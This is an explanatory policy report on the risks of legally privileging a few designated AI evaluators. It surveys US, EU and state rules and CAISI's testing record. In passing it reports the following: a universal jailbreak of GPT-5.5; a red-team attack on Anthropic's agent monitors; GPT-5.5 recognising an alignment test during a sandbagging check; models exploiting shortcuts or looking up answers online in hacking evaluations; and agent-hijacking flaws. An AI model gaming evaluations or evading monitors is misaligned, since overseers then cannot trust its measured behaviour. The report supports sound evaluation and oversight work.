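# Risks of legally privileging a small number of designated AI evaluators

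## What it means for law to designate an AI evaluator

A designated AI evaluator is an outside body that a law or regulator names, licenses or approves to test the most capable general-purpose AI models, or to audit the companies that train them. Policy writers call these companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, frontier developers. For most of the field's history, outsiders examined these models closely only when a developer invited them, usually under a private contract. In 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois all passed laws on outside evaluators (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires outside evaluators under certain conditions.

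Designating an AI evaluator in law changes its position even if its staff and methods stay the same. It may get access that others lack, customers may be required to hire it, and its opinion may settle a legal question. Whether this makes AI testing better or worse depends on what the law grants and to how many evaluators.

### What an outside evaluation involves

The word "evaluation" covers at least three kinds of work. One is the capability test, which measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to perform, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. The result depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, raised the number of tokens (the word fragments that models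 read and write) a model could use from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. The same document reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Two competent evaluators could easily report different numbers for the same model, so it matters which evaluator the law designates.

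In a safeguard test, evaluators check whether the protections around a model, such as filters and monitors, can withstand a determined attacker. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

The remaining kind of work assesses whether the developer follows its own safety policy and whether its argument that the risk is low is sound. METR (2026) did this for part of an Anthropic risk report, reviewing the company's account of the dangers of automated research and development. Weighing a company's evidence takes rather different skills from producing new facts about a model. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds it odd that writers on auditing so often treat the two as one job. A statute that licenses "evaluators" in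 general may also fail to distinguish them.

Evaluators need the developer's help to do all of this. Before release, a model exists only on the developer's own systems. After release, the public version sits behind guardrails and usage limits that can hide what the underlying model can do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish from the assessments. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

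A tester's access to a model is usually described by its depth. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Deeper access can also include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its internal activations as it works, its training data, company documents and conversations with staff. The model's written reasoning is a borderline case, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts as an occasional extra within black-box access.

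Even the small addition of seeing a model's reasoning can change a result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when given reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it had recognised an alignment test, against none of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt them.

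Evaluators cannot answer some questions without inside access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses that no public interface would have revealed.

### Access, demand and legal effect

A law can give an evaluator a right of access, which obliges the developer to open its models or records. It can guarantee demand by obliging developers to undergo evaluations. Or it can give the verdict legal effect, so that a pass or a fail changes what the developer may do or how a court treats it. Legislators treat these powers separately, although terms like "licensing" and "mandatory audit" are often too broad to distinguish them. Illinois has mandated yearly audits, Connecticut offers some help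 in civil lawsuits to companies that volunteer for evaluation and pass, and a bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office set the level of access.

In a hypothetical case, a developer, Northmere, is about to release a model, and a testing firm, Calder, wants to examine it.

Suppose the law gives Calder access to Northmere's model and nothing else. Calder's staff can study the model for a month and write up what they find, but they have to raise the money themselves. If they discover that the model helps amateurs culture a dangerous virus, Northmere can still release the model.

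If the law guarantees only demand, Northmere must buy an evaluation from Calder every year, which gives Calder an income. But Northmere still decides what Calder can examine, and an unfavorable report has no consequence for Northmere beyond embarrassment. Calder also has little reason to work hard, because a careless evaluation meets the requirement as well as a careful one. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post, makes this complaint about New York's frontier AI law.

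The law may instead give Calder's certificates only legal effect. Northmere need not hire Calder, and Calder has no right to see anything, but a certificate gives Northmere a defence if somebody sues. Northmere will probably want one, partly for that defence, which would be worth just as much if Calder's tests were poor. Scholars of credit ratings call this part of the value a regulatory licence.

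If the law gives all three to Calder alone, Northmere cannot release the model without Calder's pass, and Calder can inspect whatever it likes. A rival firm that suspects Calder has missed something cannot access the model to check, has no customers, and could not change the outcome even if it were right. A regulator that loses faith in Calder has no other evaluator to send.

This arrangement has a benefit. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, explains that a private checker has most power over a wrongdoing client when the client must have its certificate, because the checker can then stop the client by refusing to issue it. But much of the danger comes from exclusivity. Even a fairly modest right of access can matter a great deal when only one body has it, whereas a right held by every qualified researcher favours none of them over the others.

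### Five choices that people often confuse

People arguing about designation tend to confuse separate design choices. For example, someone who objects to private evaluators may actually mean evaluators whom the developer pays.

Finding a model's faults depends on how many evaluators examine that model, which can be fewer than the number a government licenses. If a government licenses ten firms but each developer hires just one of them, only one firm examines each model.

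Design
ating an evaluator involves deciding who is on the approved list and who from the list does a particular job. A regulator can control the list strictly and still leave each developer free to pick the most lenient evaluator on it, a practice known as shopping. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

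Payment can be separated from selection. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pool money in a common assessment fund, so the industry still bears the cost but no developer pays its own evaluator directly. Where developers pay directly, they can promise that the fee never depends on the result, as OpenAI does. Brundage and colleagues think this promise is necessary but insufficient, since an evaluator may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on favorable findings.

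A regulator may revoke an evaluator's licence, but a developer can often end the evaluator's work too, by not renewing its contract or by cutting off its access. An evaluator has reason to please whoever can end its work, which may be the developer rather than the authority that licensed it.

Finally, somebody decides who sees the findings. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the supervising body, anonymous aggregate results to standards bodies and policymakers, and a structured statement of scope, result and limitations to the public. The Cato Institute (2026), an American libertarian think tank, criticised a White House evaluation framework because, by its account, the public would learn neither the criteria nor the identity of the government's trusted partners. Secrecy about findings also protects the evaluator from scrutiny. Voluntary reporting has not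 solved this. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports omit basics such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and the access they had.

### Independence, capture and coverage

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence more broadly than financial independence, which is what people usually mean by the term. Under its definition, independent evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and other infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

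Taking part in an evaluation guarantees none of this. In a 2025 joint exercise of national safety institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record does not show that Kenya ran any of the models, and it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. A legal right of access would help an evaluator in that position, but it might also make the evaluator dependent on a government instead of a developer.

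Capture occurs when an evaluator comes to serve those it evaluates, or another interested party, instead of the public. A developer can capture an evaluator through fees, access and the prospect of a job, and a government can capture one too. For example, an agency that relies on a ministry for its budget may go easy on a model the ministry wants to buy, or focus on the risks the current administration cares about.

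Evaluators can also be captured without any pressure. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that many evaluators share social networks and schools of thought with the staff of the companies they examine, which risks an ideological "monoculture". Even an honest evaluator may never examine something that nobody in its circle considers dangerous. Rules about shareholdings and cooling-off periods do little to prevent this, though having evaluators with different backgrounds might do more.

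Coverage puts the point in numbers. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a model or its safeguards can go wrong, and coverage is the share of existing failure modes that a set of evaluators finds. If F is the set of all failure modes and Fᵢ the set that evaluator i finds, then

coverage = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ| / |F|.

If a model has ten failure modes and two evaluators find the same six, coverage is 60%, and the second evaluator has only confirmed the work of the first. If the second instead finds the four that the first missed and two of the same ones, coverage is 100%. Nobody knows every failure mode of a real model, so coverage has to be estimated. Coverage also depends on depth of access as well as the number of evaluators, because twenty black-box testers may all miss a fault that one tester with access to internal activations would find.

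### The three positions and where they part

One position is that a single government body should test frontier models, because the state can compel access, can handle classified information and has no product to sell. A second is that government should license and supervise a few expert private bodies, often called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and leave the testing to them. The third is that the law should guarantee access to many outside researchers, because a large and varied group will notice problems that a small one overlooks.

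The most basic disagreement is probably over whether legal privilege lowers an evaluator's standards. In the usual theory, a private checker stays honest because its reputation with many clients is worth more than any one client's favour. Langenbucher lists conditions under which this fails, including when the checker's mistakes are not visible to the market and when one client's fees outweigh the rest. Both could easily hold in AI, where there are few frontier developers and a great deal of evidence is confidential. Guaranteed customers might further weaken the incentive to stay honest, or they might free the evaluator to be strict.

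A related dispute is whether an evaluator's verdicts depend on who pays it. If they do, licensed private bodies are unreliable wherever the client pays, and whether an evaluator is public or private may matter less than who pays it.

The case for wide access depends heavily on the claim that more evaluators will find more faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thousands of people are willing to help evaluate risks, a far larger and more diverse group than the evaluators developers employ or contract. If most of them would find the same few faults, a small expert group would miss little by comparison.

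Supporters of designating only a few evaluators have to show that those evaluators can be disciplined even when there are few others to replace them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations. A regulator with two licensed evaluators may find it very hard to suspend one, and a government that runs the only evaluator would have to discipline itself.

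Wide access creates security risks, since testers with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, after incidents during outside cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI said it would review isolation, credentials and monitoring in such tests. Yet Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. Sealed computing environments, which let a tester examine a model without exposing its sensitive parts, might make deeper access safer. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that these tools probably needed to become more efficient before developers could rely on them at scale.

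## Who gets to test frontier AI models under current and proposed rules

Outside evaluators still get most of their access to frontier models by agreement with the developer. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law requiring developers to give government testers access to a model before release. Several American states and the European Union have gone further, and three proposals in Washington would go further still. These rules and proposals favour different evaluators: some favour a government office, some a short list of approved private bodies, and some whichever firm the developer hires.

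### Government institutes and the White House accord

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary arrangements, including for its tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

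Taxpayers fund both institutes, so developers have no fees to withhold from them. Developers still decide whether to sign an agreement, which version of the model to provide and how many days the testers get. An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer and its own government, but the agreement gives it no power to stop the release. The institutes don't have exclusive access, since Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.5.

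In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three US federal proposals. One would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer may therefore already need the government's agreement before a release, even though no act of Congress requires it. Reviewers in that position have much of the power of a licensing office, without a statute to set their criteria or give developers a way to appeal. The Cato Institute's objection to secret criteria and unnamed partners is strongest when applied to this arrangement.

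The White House has also brought in private auditors. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

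Each company hires its own auditor. The accord sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies will choose auditors before they know everything the auditors will check. Because the commitments are voluntary, a bad audit has no automatic legal consequence. The accord creates some demand for auditors, at least for now, but leaves each auditor to negotiate access with its client.

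### The European Union

The strongest powers now in force belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific advisory panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

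These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its recall. The experts it appoints report to the Commission but make none of these decisions. The Act does not limit how many experts the Commission may appoint, but a researcher it has not appointed gets no access under Article 92, however well qualified.

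Under the EU's code of practice, developers choose their own evaluators. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must test them and also have qualified independent external evaluators do so. A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, provided that it treats the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk. Since only a handful of organisations can do this work, the second exception could matter a lot.

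Once a model is on the market, the code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith and follow the rules on disclosure, a protection known as a safe harbour. This is probably the closest current rules come to guaranteeing access for many researchers, but the guarantee is only partial because the developer writes the criteria for applicants and decides who meets them.

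### California, New York and Illinois

*Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that regulation of frontier models should centre on safety frameworks that developers write, publish and follow. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes this approach. Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so. The law does not require audits or give outsiders a right of access.

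New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow SB 53 closely, does not require an audit either. The developer decides whether to hire an evaluator, which one to choose and how much to pay. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, which SB 315 makes annual.

California also considered giving approved evaluators a much bigger legal role. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The original bill would also have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. SB 813 failed, but Connecticut has since enacted a weaker version.

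### Connecticut's pilot

A section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) set up a pilot programme for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would have run from July 2027 to June 2030. Legislators repealed that section before it took effect and replaced it with section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), under which the pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031.

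Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five organizations for the pilot, with no minimum, so it could run with one. The pilot covers "artificial intelligence models" of any size or computing power. The state's Public Act 26-15 defines "frontier developer," but as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains, the act's frontier provisions protect employees who report serious dangers. They do not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents.

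An organization that wants approval has to name the harms it intends to cover. For each risk it must then propose:

- a definition of the acceptable level of risk
- measurable metrics that show whether this level produces good outcomes
- target levels for those metrics, with the data behind them
- a protocol for checking whether verified models keep meeting the targets

In its application, the organization must also describe its audit methods, staff qualifications, governance, conflict-of-interest policies, and procedures for correcting problems and withdrawing a verification. Where appropriate, it must explain how its methods align with outside standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

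Under the enacted text, the applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the department approves or rejects the applicant. Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates IVOs and supports the pilot, describes it differently. It says in its press release that the state sets outcome-based safety goals and the organizations work out technical criteria for meeting them. The department could still set a standard in practice by rejecting applicants until they propose a low enough level of risk. But the Act does not require it to publish a common standard, and two approved organizations could lawfully hold the same model to different standards.

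The repealed section required the department to sign a memorandum of understanding with each organization, which would have defined the scope of the programme and set minimum auditing standards. The new section drops the memorandum. The application now determines the scope, and each organization sets its own minimum standards. In its summary of the bill, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls the old and new versions "substantially similar provisions". That seems fair for most of the text, but the department has lost the chance to write its own terms into a negotiated document.

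Section 47 has the organizations assess models against "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing harm, so a verification is not a finding that a developer obeys the law. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026), however, describes the programme as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

Developers take part voluntarily and choose which approved organization to approach. Section 47 contains no rule on fees, so the developer will presumably pay. It also gives the organizations no right to see a model or any records. An organization can refuse to verify a developer that shows it too little, but the section doesn't forbid the developer from then trying another one on the list. The key qualification is that an organization must be an "independent third-party entity", a phrase the section never defines.

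In return, the developer gets a limited advantage in court. Evidence of verification is admissible only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only for a harm within the verification's approved scope. Suppose Calder verifies a medical chatbot made by Northmere, the hypothetical developer, and the chatbot recommends a dose that puts a user in hospital. When the user sues, Northmere can show the jury the verification if Calder's approved scope covers harmful medical advice, but not if it covers only hacking. Even if the jury sees the verification, the Act does not specify how much weight it should get, and Northmere can still lose.

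If the state's attorney general takes Northmere to court over the same chatbot, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption, inference or defence. The programme is also meant to cover data privacy harms, but a user who sues over leaked medical records may not be claiming personal injury or property damage. Northmere could then be unable to use a valid privacy verification in that lawsuit. As a result, developers may mostly want to buy verification against physical harm.

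A developer loses the benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the organization, or failed to make a correction that the organization required. The drafting is awkward because this exception removes the whole evidence rule, including both the permission to use verification in private suits and the ban on using it against the state. Legislators can hardly have meant a reckless developer to escape the ban, but a court may have to settle the point. The section also doesn't address failed verifications, so the ordinary rules of evidence would determine whether an injured user could tell a jury that Calder had turned Northmere down.

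Approved organizations must share data with the department and report to it every year. They must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment. The commissioner can suspend or revoke their approval. The department must evaluate the pilot with a policy institute at the University of Connecticut by December 31, 2028. The rewrite delayed the pilot's start by three months but kept this deadline, so the evaluation can cover at most 15 months of operation. The criteria suggested in the Connecticut General Assembly's text include industry participation, effects on innovation and the effectiveness of the verification standards. They do not specifically include whether the organizations stayed independent of their clients, or whether two of them would reach the same verdict on the same model. The institute could add those questions,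 which are probably the most useful ones for anybody deciding whether to copy the pilot.

Other states may well copy Connecticut's programme. According to Fathom, Virginia has passed a law directing a state commission to study IVOs. The evaluation of Connecticut's programme must include proposals for reciprocity, under which states would recognise one another's programmes. Reciprocity could make Connecticut's five places much more valuable, because their benefits would extend beyond one small state's courts.

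### Three proposals in Congress

The oldest of the federal proposals began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors, introduced the draft's frontier oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared.

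As introduced, FRONTIER had two tiers. Large developers would have undergone a yearly audit, while very large ones would have had to use a licensed IVO. Auditors would have seen unredacted records, and their pay could not have depended on the result. Both provisions address familiar problems, but only in part. A right to see records lets an auditor check a company's account of its own tests, but it does not let the auditor run new tests on a version of the model without safeguards. The rule on pay does not resolve Brundage and colleagues' worry about the auditor's next contract. The licensed organizations in the upper tier would also have had very few possible clients, which makes Langenbucher's doubts about reputation more pressing.

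Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues compare the new text with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the draft that FRONTIER grew out of. The proposals differ on who does the testing and which requirements developers must meet.

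The revised FRONTIER Act relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards for them to check developers against. The meaning of an IVO's verdict would therefore depend on the benchmark it used instead. If that benchmark were the developer's own safety policy, a developer with a weak policy would find it easier to pass.

MONITOR also leaves the testing to IVOs, but it would make government approval a condition of releasing an advanced model. The regulator would formally make the decision, but if it had few technical staff, it might have little to go on except the IVO's report. The private evaluator's opinion would then come close to determining whether a company may sell its product. No arrangement now in force gives a private evaluator's findings that much weight. A regulator able to repeat some of the tests would depend on the report much less.

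The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including use by the developer's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Under SAFE, CAISI would gain powers well beyond testing. It could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them, and it could require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They judge SAFE the strongest of the three but see timing as its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the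 other measures would take 18 months to start.

SAFE is the only one of the three proposals with backers from both parties. Obernolte, who co-led the first version of FRONTIER, has not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking. None of them is law, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who tests, and who chooses them | What the developer must provide | What a finding does in law |
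|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute agreements | Voluntary, in force | Government institutes, publicly funded | What it has agreed to provide | Nothing directly |
| US pre-release review | Current practice, no act of Congress | Federal government | A model for review before release | No effect fixed by statute, though release may depend on it in practice |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 | Auditors hired by each company | No set access | Nothing directly |
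| EU AI Act | In force | AI Office, or any number of experts it appoints | Access on demand, including source code | Can lead to required fixes, restriction or recall |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in force | Qualified evaluators chosen by the developer | Outside tests, with exceptions; free access for some evaluators after release | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Anyone the developer chooses, or nobody | Published information about its use of outsiders | Nothing directly |
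| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Outside auditors | A yearly audit | A completed audit meets the yearly duty |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Enacted; runs October 2027 to March 2031 | Up to five approved organizations; the developer chooses among them | Nothing, unless it volunteers | Verification is admissible in some private suits over injury or property damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, revised since July | IVOs; the July text required licensed ones for very large developers | Yearly audits and unredacted records in the July text | Revised text lets the government block dangerous models |
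| MONITOR Act | Proposed | IVOs | Advanced models for approval before release | Informs a government decision that release depends on |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models for testing before internal or external use | Commerce Secretary can block release |

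## The case for a single government evaluator

People who want one public body to test frontier models often point out that few companies train them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier labs. Governments tend to license private assessors when officials have too much work to do themselves, as the US government does for the cloud services its agencies buy, but it isn't clear that five labs would create that much work. Khan thinks a government team could be faster to set up, because a private market of AI assessors would have to start almost from nothing. The team might also be harder to capture, because the companies it tests wouldn't be paying it.

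Members of both parties have proposed such laws. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Blumenthal wanted to ensure "that a federal entity is on the lookout", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government testers inside the companies, do not trust the industry to regulate itself. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

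A government can also use knowledge that it can't share. For example, a tester checking whether a model helps people build a biological weapon needs to know which step usually stops amateurs to tell whether the model's answer gets them past it. Officials have good reason to keep that step secret. Khan accepts this advantage but points out that the clearances and channels for passing such material to AI testers mostly don't exist yet.

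A government evaluator could also compel developers to cooperate. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the testing, but the bill sets no pass mark, so they could release a model that did terribly. The sponsors wanted Congress to have test data before it decided on permanent rules.

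The last advantage is that voters can punish the politicians in charge of a public tester if it fails, which they can't do to the directors of a private firm. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking that government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. On audits, however, the letter asks only that they be mandatory and independent, and a private auditor could meet that request. Support for public standards is therefore probably wider than support for a public tester.

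### What government testers have found

The safety institutes show that governments can do this work competently. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a hijacking technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By May 2026 CAISI had extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

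CAISI has also caught a developer's scores flattering its model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published figures that put its V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from exam research, in which the probability that model i solves task j is

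pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On the resulting scale V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Since 200 points triple the odds of success, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

Much of the gap came from tests that developers couldn't prepare for. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science benchmark, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had also fixed its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

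The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated network attack. TechInformed reported that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

These results are good evidence that public testers can be competent, but weaker evidence that the public tester should be the only one, because anybody can download V4 Pro and a private group could write its own secret benchmark. OpenAI also gave CAISI access to ChatGPT Agent voluntarily.

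### Who chooses what the testers look at

A government evaluator answers to voters through elected politicians, who can also direct its work. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, is a mild example. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the company's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but NIST's announcement gives no equivalent figure for official American narratives.

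Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models, accused NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. That is a fair objection to how Lutnick presented the results, but it doesn't make the jailbreak figures wrong.

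The administration can reasonably defend having CAISI evaluate Chinese frontier models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to do so, and an elected government may set its testers' priorities. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so the results were of some use to Americans.

CAISI has also published results that don't suit the political message. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. When CAISI checked for cheating on a set of hacking exercises, it caught GPT-5 looking up answers online three times and OpenAI's o3 once, but didn't catch DeepSeek's R1 doing so. Politics seems to have influenced which models CAISI writes up and how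 ministers describe the results more than it has influenced the scores.

A sole evaluator doesn't find failures in areas it hasn't been told to examine. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and that data privacy and the integrity of information also need independent testers. Hatheway also doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, because CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

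CAISI's priorities changed with its name. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Four months earlier, the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Both governments can defend these choices, but neither needed a new law to make them.

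CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration appointed Collin Burns to run it in April 2026, and he left within a week. Sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict, according to a Ukrainian article that draws on American press reports (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). A recent employee of a company that CAISI tests does have a conflict of interest, although the usual remedy would be recusal. The next director, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months without a public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

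The conflict with Anthropic is the most serious example of the problem. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes how the courts have divided. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

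The government's position has some merit, since an army may reasonably worry about a supplier that can change a product after delivery, and no customer has to accept a seller's terms. But the same government also tests Anthropic's models. In June 2026, CAISI's parent department issued an export-control order that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, when Lutnick said Anthropic's safety plans satisfied him. CAISI has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy, according to NIST.

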